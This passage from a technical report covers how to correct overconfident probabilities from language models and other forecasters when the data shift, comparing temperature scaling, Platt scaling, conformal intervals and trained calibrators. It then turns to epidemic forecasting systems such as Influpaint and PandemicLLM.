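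| Correction | Fitted to | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | One other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature | One other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature | The seven other tasks together | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

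Temperature scaling did best, but its best score barely beats the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. The original judges were so overconfident that a high temperature helped mostly by pulling their probabilities towards 50%, which is fairly safe on any task. Platt scaling also carried over the old task's success rate. In a fifth of the fits to another task, its slope fell almost to zero, so the corrected judge gave nearly the same probability to every answer.

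Reusing Platt scaling fitted to another task was riskier for judge models that started with better Brier scores. For four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with an average Brier score of 0.299, it worsened results in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 answers from the new task improved it to 0.180. The Claude results cover only one model and eight tasks of 40 questions each.

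Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested temperature scaling on the four preference-trained models that Xiao and colleagues had studied. They fitted the temperature either to Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset, or to exam questions like those in the test. The table gives the ECE on exam questions.

| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from exam questions |
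|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The borrowed temperature made calibration worse for two of the models. Jin and colleagues propose a training method, CALM, that rewards the model for spreading its probabilities more evenly while still fitting the training answers. Training with CALM on Alpaca lowered the ECE on exam questions to between 0.038 and 0.105, though Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. A temperature fitted to exam questions gave a lower ECE than CALM for all four models and left accuracy unchanged. CALM is therefore most useful when a developer has no labels from the new task.

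The same pattern appears with harmful-content filters, although the evidence concerns decisions, not probabilities. *Baszta* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts harmful Polish text into categories. Its macro F1 (a measure of correct detection averaged over categories) was 0.178 on a new dataset. Platt and isotonic corrections fitted to the original data raised this only to about 0.22. Temperatures and decision thresholds fitted to 172 examples from the new dataset gave 0.699 on another 348. Most of that gain must come from the thresholds, because a temperature can't change how the texts in a category rank.

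### Fine-tuning and correcting with the same examples

A developer with a few hundred labelled examples could use them to fine-tune the model, correct its probabilities, or both. Estienne and colleagues compared these options on five text-classification datasets, with Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 32 to 512 examples for film reviews (SST-2) and news articles (AG News), and 154 to 2,464 for bank customers' questions (Banking77), which fall into 77 classes.

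They scored the probabilities by normalised cross-entropy, which is the model's cross-entropy divided by that of a forecaster who always states the base rate of each class. A model that scores 1 does no better than this forecaster, and lower scores are better. The table gives the median scores for Llama, with the smallest training set first and the largest second.

| Dataset | Examples | Original | Affine scaling only | SFT only | SFT, then temperature |
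|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32 / 512 | 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.33 |
| AG News | 32 / 512 | 1.49 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.20 |
| DBPedia | 56 / 896 | 2.01 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 80 / 1,280 | 1.09 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.34 |
| Banking77 | 154 / 2,464 | 2.24 | 0.60 / 0.48 | 1.05 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.11 |

Fine-tuning on 32 film reviews cut Llama's errors by two thirds but left its probabilities no better than the base rates. LoRA training had overfitted, and the model gave its few remaining wrong answers such high probabilities that they cancelled the gain from making fewer errors. Affine scaling alone improved little with more data because it has so few parameters.

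Temperature scaling is the obvious remedy for overconfidence, but fitting it takes some care. If the developer fits the temperature to the examples used for fine-tuning, it comes out close to 1, because the model is already calibrated on those. Setting aside some examples for the temperature avoids this, but the model then learns the task from fewer. Estienne and colleagues get around the problem by training twice:

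1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on 70% of the examples.
2. Fit the temperature to that copy's probabilities on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy on all the examples, and apply the temperature from step 2 to it.

The procedure assumes that both copies are overconfident to about the same degree. For Llama, it matched or beat every alternative in the table. It also beat early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out examples stops falling. Early stopping improved the probabilities but usually led to more classification errors.

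Fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling failed once with Qwen, on SST-2 with 32 reviews. The original model scored 0.32 (lower is better), fine-tuning raised this to 0.45, and temperature scaling, with a temperature fitted on only about ten reviews, raised it to 0.53. With 512 reviews, the procedure scored 0.20, the same as affine scaling without fine-tuning.

Estienne and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often ineffective without fine-tuning, and that adding offsets worked much better. The original models favoured some class names over others, which a temperature can't correct. Fine-tuning removed that bias, and after it a single temperature worked better than the more flexible corrections. The correction with a separate slope for each class needed regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme fits), especially on the smaller datasets.

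All of these tests used the same prompts and the same kind of text for fitting and testing. Estienne and colleagues expect the probabilities to get worse if either changes.

### Combining a large old dataset with a small new one

Developers often have thousands of labelled cases from one population and a few dozen from another. *BUDDY*, a method presented in 2026, is designed for this situation. It first trains an ensemble of correctors on the large dataset. It then fits a separate temperature to each group of cases, since a model may be overconfident about one kind of question but not another. Finally, it adapts the correction to the new population, giving more weight to old cases that resemble new ones.

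Such weights usually come from a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell old cases from new. If it gives an old case a probability $c$ of being new, and the two sets are equally large, the weight is

$$w = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

An old case that looks 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 4, and one that looks 20% likely gets a weight of 1/4. *BUDDY* also tilts the average of the losses, so each case's influence on the fit depends on the size of its loss. The method has finite-sample guarantees for the group temperatures and the resulting calibration error. With few target examples, it consistently improved calibration over the alternatives on multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

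*BUDDY* assumes that both datasets concern the same task and overlap. Without overlap, the weights become useless. This happened in Afrin and Shihab's transfers between tasks, where the usual capping of extreme weights left the weights nearly equal. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) addresses the same problem by collecting data from several sources, clustering the data, and fitting a correction to each cluster.

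Some methods need no labels from the new population. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts a chat model's confidence to match that of a pretrained model without preference training, using only questions on which the two agree. With Gemma 3 12B as the reference, this lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070. The method works only if the reference model is calibrated on the new questions, which can't be checked without labels.

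### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, produces intervals with guaranteed coverage from almost any model. It doesn't correct the probability of a single event. To get 90% intervals for, say, the number of days a patient will be ill:

1. Set aside $n$ cases with known outcomes that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Compute the absolute error of the model's forecast for each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
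3. Take the error in position $\lceil 0.9\,(n+1)\rceil$, and call it $q$.
4. For a new patient, report the forecast plus or minus $q$.

With 99 past patients, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If the new patient is like the others, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This coverage doesn't depend on the model's quality, but a poor model has wider intervals.

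If the model already produces intervals, the developer can measure how far each outcome falls outside its interval and widen all the intervals accordingly. For a question with several options, the score is one minus the probability of the right option, and the result is a set of options. For a yes-or-no event, the set may contain both answers, which gives the user very little information.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this requirement, but weekly counts during an epidemic don't, and neither do patient data in which the new patients are of a different kind from the old ones.

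Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration sets. The table shows how much the true coverage of 90% intervals varies between sets. The last column gives the distance from the forecast to either end of the interval if errors follow a normal distribution; the ideal is 1.64 standard deviations.

| Calibration cases | True coverage in the middle 80% of sets | Distance to either end, in standard deviations |
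|---|---|---|
| 9 | 77–99% | 1.2–2.5 |
| 99 | 86–94% | 1.5–1.9 |
| 999 | 89–91% | 1.6–1.7 |

With eight cases or fewer, the position calculated in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the interval has to be infinite. A 99% interval needs at least 99 cases. The guarantee does not apply to particular groups, so coverage could be 95% for young patients and 70% for old ones.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the method to covariate shift in 2019. They weight each old case by how many times as common such cases are in the new population as in the old one. They weight the new case the same way and treat its unknown error as infinite. The interval then extends to the smallest error for which the old cases with errors no larger than that make up at least 90% of the total weight. Coverage is again at least 90% if the weights are exactly right and the relation between inputs and outcomes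 hasn't changed.

Suppose 10 of 100 past patients lived in a nursing home, but 90% of future patients will. Weighting the past cases to match the future mix gives each resident a weight of 9 and everyone else about 0.11, so the 100 cases carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. For a new resident, a 90% interval must extend at least as far as the largest error among the ten past residents. A 95% interval is infinite, because the new patient accounts for 8% of the total weight, more than the 5% the interval may leave out.

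For data that arrive in sequence, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021. It adjusts the miss rate $\alpha_t$ used to build each interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the desired miss rate, $m_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. After $N$ steps, the overall miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

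$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma N},$$

whatever the data do. No assumption about shift is necessary, but the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Starting from $\alpha_1=0.1$, the bound is 0.02 after 1,000 forecasts, 0.19 after 100 and 0.63 after a 30-week flu season. It also permits the misses to come all together. After a run of misses, $\alpha_t$ can fall below zero, and the next interval is then infinite.

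### Bayesian LoRA and ensembles

Many different LoRA matrices can fit a few hundred examples about equally well and still give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary LoRA keeps one of them. Bayesian LoRA learns a distribution $q$ over the matrices, draws several versions when it makes a prediction, and averages their probabilities. The average is less confident wherever the versions disagree. Training maximises

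$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{data}\mid W)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\text{prior}),$$

where the first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises distance from a broad starting distribution. Without the second term, $q$ could shrink to a single version and become ordinary LoRA.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes each matrix through a smaller random one, which adds about 420,000 parameters and 20% to the training time. It reports reductions in ECE of up to 84%, but the training also used label smoothing, which can lower ECE by itself. The method had the lowest ECE on three of four subjects under large shifts. A Laplace approximation, which estimates the spread of plausible matrices after training, did better in-domain and under small shifts.

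A method can lower error under shift and still be poorly calibrated. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares several such methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One of them, C-LoRA, had an ECE of 0.07 and 0.06 on two test sets that differed slightly from its training questions, but 0.26 and 0.30 on two that differed a lot. On the latter two, it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

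Ensembles did well under shift in Ovadia and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, but those networks started from different random weights. Fine-tuned copies of a language model normally start from the same pretrained weights and train on the same examples, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. In *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025), an ensemble's ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.25 on six tasks. On five of them, the ECE was about two thirds to three quarters of the error rate, so averaging had removed only part of the overconfidence.

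### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Temperature and Platt scaling apply the same correction to every forecast of 80%, whatever the question. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to correct another model's forecast using both the forecast and the question. The small model can learn, for instance, that the forecasting model overestimates the chance of new laws but not of election wins, and it needs no access to that model's internals.

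The calibrator outputs a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible values of the event's probability. Dai and colleagues use the mean, which is $r/(r+s)$ for $\mathrm{Beta}(r,s)$, as the corrected forecast. The spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is. $\mathrm{Beta}(30,20)$ and $\mathrm{Beta}(3,2)$ both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. Training on a single yes-or-no outcome can't distinguish them, because the cross-entropy depends only on the mean. The training therefore also compares the curve with the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus, or of market prices over time on Polymarket. In practice, the calibrator combines five Beta curves so that it can represent divided opinion.

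Dai and colleagues trained it on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. They also tested it on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that had supplied no training data. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B's forecasts.

| Correction | Brier score, main test | ECE, main test | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
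|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

On the main test, the calibrator was only slightly better than isotonic regression by Brier score and slightly worse by ECE. On Kalshi, the calibrator improved the forecasts but the two simple corrections made them worse, probably because the two tests had different base rates. Yes-or-no predictions were right about 83% of the time on the main test despite weak discrimination, which suggests that most of those events didn't happen. On Kalshi, they were right only 60% of the time. The simple corrections had probably learned to lower most forecasts, while the calibrator could take the question into account.

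The comparison isn't quite even. The simple corrections used 1,917 validation questions, a quarter as many as the calibrator was trained on, and Dai and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the probability instead of its log-odds. Much of the calibrator's performance also comes from the questions alone, since it still had a Brier score of 0.140 on the main test without any initial forecast.

Human forecasts improved discrimination more than calibration. Claude Sonnet 4's original forecasts had an AUC of 0.723. Training on outcomes alone raised it to 0.732, and adding human forecasts raised it to 0.742.

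The calibrator also helped models already trained to forecast. On the main test, the Brier score of the model from *Future-as-Label* fell from 0.137 to 0.132. Without the calibrator, that model had an ECE of 0.046 on the main test and 0.159 on Kalshi, so its calibration depended heavily on the source of the questions.

### How many labels each correction needs

The noise in a fitted offset $b$ roughly indicates what a small sample can support. If all the forecasts are equal and the slope is fixed at 1, the standard error of $b$ is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the true frequency and $n$ is the number of independent cases, or the effective sample size if the cases are correlated. The table gives the range in which the corrected forecast would typically fall, one standard error either side of the truth.

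| Labelled cases | True frequency 50% | True frequency 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38–62% | 2–14% |
| 100 | 45–55% | 3–8% |
| 1,000 | 48–52% | 4–6% |

With tens of labels from the new population, a correction should fit only one parameter. A temperature is the natural choice for an overconfident model, and Afrin and Shihab's results with 16 labels support it. If the model's main error is a wrong base rate, an offset with the slope fixed at 1 makes more sense. The failure with Qwen on SST-2 shows that a correction fitted on about ten labels can make good probabilities worse, so a model that already seems well calibrated may be better left uncorrected.

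A few hundred labels are enough for Platt scaling, for Estienne and colleagues' procedure, or for conformal intervals whose coverage is within a few percentage points of 90%. With many classes, the per-class offsets may still need regularisation. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar threshold for judges that grade on a scale from 1 to 5. With 100 human-graded examples, a simple linear correction reproduced the distribution of human grades better than a flexible neural one, but with 1,500 the neural one was better on every measure.

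Labels are usually more useful for fitting a new correction than for checking a borrowed one. Afrin and Shihab's test rejects a borrowed correction only when its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. With a limit of 10 percentage points and 1,024 labels from each task, the test rejected only 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded the limit.

With thousands of labels, isotonic regression and trained calibrators become practical, but further fine-tuning is then an alternative. The evidence for these thresholds is patchy. Estienne and colleagues varied the number of labels without any shift, while Afrin and Shihab tested real shifts with only 16 labels from the new task. More labels also don't help if they come from the wrong population. The Platt correction for Qwen3-32B was fitted to 1,917 such labels and raised the model's ECE on Kalshi from 0.097 to 0.148.

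## Epidemic forecasts

Epidemic forecasters rarely have labelled examples that resemble future cases, because the virus, people's immunity and the way hospitals count patients can all change between waves.

### What forecasters predict and why the data shift

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, a project in which research teams submit weekly forecasts during flu season. The teams currently predict the number of new hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza in each state over the next few weeks. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub does the same for COVID-19. Evaluators judge both sets of forecasts by coverage and weighted interval score (WIS).

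Many things can make an old wave a poor guide to the next:

| Change | Effect on a model fitted to earlier waves |
|---|---|
| New variant | The same number of cases may grow faster or put more people in hospital. |
| Immunity | Vaccination and past infections leave fewer people at risk, and protection fades at a rate that is hard to measure. |
| Policy and behaviour | A lockdown can turn growth into decline within weeks. |
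| Testing | Reported cases rise or fall without any change in infections. |
| Revision | The latest counts are incomplete when the forecast is due. |

Suppose one in 20 reported COVID-19 cases leads to a hospital admission. If people switch to home tests and only half as many infections reach the official count, the ratio becomes one in 10. A model that predicts admissions from reported cases will then forecast half the actual number. This is concept shift, because the same input now goes with a different outcome.

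The forecast targets also change. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) covers six seasons of forecasts of influenza-like illness, up to 2019–20, and four of hospital admissions, from 2021–22 to 2024–25. Four seasons is very little history, and the timing of the peak varied, from the spring of 2022 in the first season to early December in the second. One of the flu experts in *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) based a forecast on "only two seasons without extreme COVID-19 interference".

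Experts can partly make up for short records with knowledge that isn't in the counts, such as how well a vaccine matches the circulating strain. In the same study, experts gave a probability of 25% to the observed share of influenza cases that were of the H3 type, while a competing computer model gave it 6%. Language models might help in a similar way, because they can process a report on a new variant before its effects appear in hospital data.

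### The record of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The largest body of evidence comes from conventional forecasting models, not language models. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Johansson et al., 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases one to four weeks ahead. Twenty-four teams submitted them to the Hub between August 2020 and December 2021.

Most of the models beat a naive baseline, and ensembles, which combine several models, did best. But during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell within the 95% intervals. Forecasts were generally worst when cases were rising or falling quickly.

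Averaging over the whole period would hide much of the poor coverage during growth phases. If a quarter of the forecasts fall in growth phases and have 45% coverage, and the rest have 97%, overall coverage is 84%. That looks like mild overconfidence, but most of the misses occur in the weeks when hospitals need to prepare.

Johansson and colleagues defined the phases by the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Forecasters don't know its future value, so selecting weeks by it partly selects them by their outcome, which can make even good forecasts look bad. This effect probably can't explain the whole failure. Calibrated 95% intervals miss 5% of outcomes on average. Even if every miss fell in a growth phase, coverage there would drop below 50% only if growth phases made up less than a tenth of the forecasts. The 9.7 million forecasts are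 far from independent, but the failure recurred in all three waves.

Growth is hard to forecast because errors compound. If cases double every two weeks when a model expects them to stay level, they will be four times the forecast after four weeks. Intervals based on errors from calmer periods are too narrow to include such increases. Adaptive conformal inference widens intervals after a miss, but the first miss in a four-week-ahead forecast can't be seen until four weeks after the forecast is made, when much of the growth may be over.

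### Revised counts

Hospitals and health departments keep adding late reports and correcting errors, so the count for a given week can change long after it is first published. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* warned that low reporting rates in several states could affect the validity of the forecasts.

Forecast intervals will be too narrow if the model treats the first reported count as final when it is later revised. Suppose weekly changes in admissions have a standard deviation of 10%, and revisions to the latest count add an independent error of the same size. The total error then has a standard deviation of about 14%. A model that allows only for the weekly change will produce 50% intervals that cover 37% of outcomes and 95% intervals that cover 83%. Coverage will be even lower if early counts are usually too low.

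A retrospective test can miss this problem completely if researchers download the data years later, because the model then gets the final count for each past week. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) treats this as a form of leakage. It can happen even when the researchers remove every observation from after the forecast date.

### Influpaint in live and retrospective tests

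*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) reports both kinds of test for Influpaint, which is not a language model but a diffusion model, a type of model used to generate images. Influpaint represents a flu season as an image in which each row is a place, each column is a week and brightness shows the number of admissions. To make a forecast, it starts with the weeks observed so far and fills in the rest of the image 512 times. The spread of the 512 versions gives the prediction intervals.

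The training data contained 20 real examples from flu surveillance and 1,240 simulated ones. Lemaitre and Lessler repeated the real examples until they made up 30% of the mix. Compared with training on this mix, training on the real examples alone gave a weighted interval score (WIS) about 9% worse, and training on the simulations alone gave one about 12% worse.

They submitted live forecasts to FluSight for three seasons. They also ran a later version of the model retrospectively on two of those seasons, using final counts up to each forecast date. The FluSight ensemble, the median of the teams' forecasts, provides a comparison.

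| Season | Forecasts | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Influpaint, live | 36% | – |
| 2023–24 | Influpaint, live | 28.7% | 71.7% |
| 2023–24 | Influpaint, retrospective | 48% | 85% |
| 2023–24 | FluSight ensemble | 50% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | Influpaint, live | 14.8% | 52.6% |
| 2024–25 | Influpaint, retrospective | 51% | 85% |
| 2024–25 | FluSight ensemble | 50% | 76% |

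Influpaint looked close to calibrated in its retrospective results, but in live use it was badly overconfident every season, most of all in the last one.

Revised data can't be the only reason for the gap, because the live forecasts came from earlier versions of the model. The first version had a fault that left a jump between the observed and generated weeks. Lemaitre and Lessler also compared design choices on the same two seasons as the retrospective test, which may have made the result look too good. The teams behind the ensemble also had only unrevised counts, yet its 50% intervals covered half of the outcomes in both seasons. Calibration is therefore possible with early data, but the model has to allow for revision. Influpaint does not, and its developers suggest adding a step that estimates the final value of recent counts.

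Live and complete data sometimes lead to more similar conclusions. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes conventional epidemic models that ran weekly from May to October 2025. Their developers later compared the live results with an analysis of the complete data and judged that the live analyses had performed reasonably well.

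Influpaint had its worst coverage but its best ranking in 2024–25, when it came first of 36 models on average WIS and on the average error of its medians. Although WIS is a proper score, an accurate median can make up for intervals that are too narrow. If errors follow a normal distribution, a forecaster whose 50% intervals cover only 15% of outcomes has a WIS about a fifth worse than it would have with intervals of the right width around the same median. A rival with well-calibrated intervals but much less accurate medians would still score worse.

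Influpaint's first place may also depend on which weeks each team covered. Teams qualified for the ranking if they submitted at least 70% of the forecasts, so their averages may cover different sets of forecasts. Influpaint came eleventh on relative WIS, which measures each model against a baseline. A high rank on WIS is therefore not enough to show that a model's intervals are calibrated.

### How PandemicLLM turns an epidemic into text

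Of the systems here, PandemicLLM comes closest to a test of a fine-tuned language model's probabilities on a later stage of an epidemic. Du, Zhao and colleagues built it from Meta's open model LLaMA 2, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (*Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, 2024). It predicts, one or three weeks ahead, whether COVID-19 hospitalisations in a US state will show a substantial or moderate decrease, no clear change, or a moderate or substantial increase. For the one-week forecast, a substantial increase means a rise of more than 3 per 100,000 people over a smoothed earlier rate.

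Each prompt describes one state in one week in about 300 words. Du and colleagues convert the data as follows:

1. They rank the states on population features and the quality of health care, and replace each rank with a phrase such as "higher than the national average".
2. They describe policies on schools, workplaces, gatherings and masks in sentences, and note any change since the week before.
3. They have ChatGPT summarise the recent trend in vaccinations and other series in a sentence.
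4. They summarise official reports on new variants, covering how infectious and severe each one is and how well it evades immunity, and add its share of recent cases.
5. They pass the recent hospitalisation rates through a small recurrent network, which turns them into a vector that takes the place of one token in the prompt.

The last step matters because language models split numbers into awkward pieces. Adding the network improved accuracy by 17% to 24%.

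The data cover 50 states for 104 weeks, from January 2021 to January 2023. Du and colleagues used the records up to September 2022 for training and validation, and the following 16 weeks for testing. They left LLaMA 2's main layers unchanged and trained only the recurrent network, token embeddings and output layer. The training set had roughly 3,500 records, but they came from the same few national waves.

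The test weeks come after all of the fine-tuning data and almost entirely after LLaMA 2's pretraining data, which according to Meta end in September 2022. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned the outcomes in advance. But the test was retrospective, so the forecasts were not published before the outcomes.

### What PandemicLLM's confidence is worth

Du and colleagues added a token for each of the five categories and read off each token's probability after the words "The answer is". The model's confidence is the highest of these five probabilities.

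ScienceBlog's *AI Tool Predicts Disease Outbreaks Using ChatGPT Technology* reports that when confidence was at least 85%, accuracy was 75% for one-week forecasts and 77% for three-week forecasts. Du and colleagues' original paper gives lower figures for the 13-billion-parameter model, 73% and 64%. The difference may arise because the journal version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (2025), used a 19-month test instead of a 16-week one.

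These results show overconfidence, although ScienceBlog and Du and colleagues present them as a sign of reliability. More confident forecasts were right more often, which is evidence of discrimination, but forecasts with at least 85% confidence should be right at least 85% of the time. They were overconfident by at least 12 percentage points one week ahead and 21 points three weeks ahead in the original figures, and by at least 10 and 8 points in the later figures. A calibrated model would make fewer highly confident forecasts about the more distant future, but they would be right just as often.

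Chance could account for some of this. The original test had 800 forecasts for each horizon, from 50 states that all went through the same autumn wave. If the highly confident forecasts carried as much information as 20 independent ones, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points. A gap of 12 points would then be weak evidence of overconfidence, while a gap of 21 points would be hard to explain by chance.

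The Brier scores also suggest a problem with the probabilities. They sum the squared errors over all five categories here, so giving each category 20% would score 0.80. PrevTrend is a simple baseline that forecasts the same probabilities for every state, equal to the latest share of states in each category. The "constant" columns, calculated from the reported accuracies, show what each forecaster would have scored if it had kept its first choices, always given them a probability equal to its test accuracy, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other four categories.

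| Forecaster | Accuracy, 1 week | Brier, 1 week | Constant, 1 week | Accuracy, 3 weeks | Brier, 3 weeks | Constant, 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrevTrend | 47.1% | 0.660 | 0.708 | 34.3% | 0.761 | 0.774 |
| PandemicLLM 7B | 55.4% | 0.668 | 0.643 | 45.4% | 0.739 | 0.719 |
| PandemicLLM 13B | 56.0% | 0.634 | 0.638 | 46.4% | 0.695 | 0.713 |
| PandemicLLM 70B | 57.1% | 0.667 | 0.628 | 48.6% | 0.687 | 0.698 |

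In one-week-ahead forecasts, all three language models chose the right category more often than PrevTrend, but the smallest and largest had slightly worse Brier scores than it did. Both would have scored better by stating the same confidence every time. This constant has an unfair advantage because it uses accuracy from the test itself, but a model whose probabilities reflect real differences between cases should still beat it, as PrevTrend's crude probabilities did. In three-week-ahead forecasts, the two larger models beat the constant.

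Du and colleagues also tested how the model responded to a new variant. The first official report on the BQ.1 variant came out on 27 October 2022, and BQ.1 was dominant by December. Including information about variants reduced the 13-billion-parameter model's weighted squared error by 28.2% on average and raised its confidence by 20.1%. The improvement came from text that a purely numerical model could not process. The lower error does not show that the extra confidence was justified, and the model's most confident forecasts were already right less often than their confidence implied.

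The direction of the errors also matters to hospital planners. When the 13-billion-parameter model predicted a substantial increase, hospitalisations rose at least moderately in 74% of cases one week ahead and 62% three weeks ahead. The other 38% of three-week predictions of a substantial increase were followed by a stable or falling trend.

### Language models that forecast a single number

Most other studies of language models in this field can't test calibration, because their models give a single number with no probability or interval.

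The broadest study is by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, in *PLOS Digital Health*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA on monthly counts of 79 diseases in China and the United States. They treated cases and deaths in China as separate tasks, which made 111 tasks in total, and trained a separate model for each. A model for a Chinese disease had about 116 months of training data, and one for an American disease had about 58. The input is a short Chinese sentence naming the month, the disease and whether to predict cases or deaths, and an added output layer produces the count.

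Averaged across all tasks, the language model ranked slightly better than each of six statistical and machine-learning models, but only the difference from XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was statistically significant. The language model did worse than XGBoost and one of the statistical models on blood-borne diseases. Wu and colleagues measured only the size of the errors, so their study provides no evidence about calibration.

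The test months all come after the fine-tuning data, running from November 2021 to February 2025 in China and from May 2022 to December 2023 in the United States. But Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so its pretraining data may cover most of these months. Wu and colleagues checked for memorised counts by asking the original model for the test values directly. Its median error was more than a million cases or deaths, so it probably had not memorised the tables. The check can't rule out more general knowledge, such as that influenza surged in China after the government lifted its COVID-19 restrictions.

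A developer could add conformal intervals to such a model from its errors on the validation months. In China, those months ran from about September 2018 to October 2021, so more than half fell during the pandemic, when restrictions changed the spread of many diseases. Errors from those months might be a poor guide to the years after the restrictions ended, and the usual coverage guarantee would not apply.

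In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) gave a language model eight weeks of COVID-19 hospitalisations in each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and asked for the next value. The model did not consistently beat simple methods such as repeating the last value. Results were more stable when the language model predicted other indicators, such as ventilator use, and a statistical model took those predictions as inputs. Makkuni and Joshi call the resulting forecasts "better-calibrated", but each is a single number, so the term doesn't refer to probabilities.

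*EpiLLM* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps a language model's weights fixed and trains small networks around it to predict regional COVID-19 cases in four European countries from past cases and people's movements. The training minimises the distance between predicted and actual counts, so it does not reward the system for representing its uncertainty. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) compares 17 neural networks for numerical series, rather than language models, on US influenza data. Neither study reports prediction intervals.

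Language models can produce intervals when asked, but on Qin and Andriushchenko's general numerical questions, every tested model's intervals contained too few of the correct answers. Epidemic counts during a growth phase may well be harder.

### GABLE and simulated behaviour

A language model can also supply one part of a conventional epidemic model. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called GABLE. It starts from diaries in which people in France recorded everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. A language model receives each diary, along with the current policies and the state of the epidemic, and predicts which meetings would still take place. GABLE combines these predictions into a table of contacts between age groups. An epidemic model uses the table to project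 infections and hospital admissions for the next week, and the projection becomes part of the language model's next input.

The simulated behaviour was plausible. Before the pandemic, people had an average of 12.7 contacts a day. For the first lockdown, the averages simulated by three language models ranged from 3.2 to 3.7, compared with 3.4 estimated from data on people's movements. For the second lockdown, the models' averages varied more, from 4.0 to 5.8.

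Mao and colleagues then made four-week forecasts from each of 13 consecutive weeks between September and December 2020, using GPT-4o mini. GABLE's average WIS was 1,298. The same epidemic model with contacts estimated from movement data scored 2,443, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. One week ahead, GABLE was no better than the best statistical method, so its advantage came from the longer forecasts.

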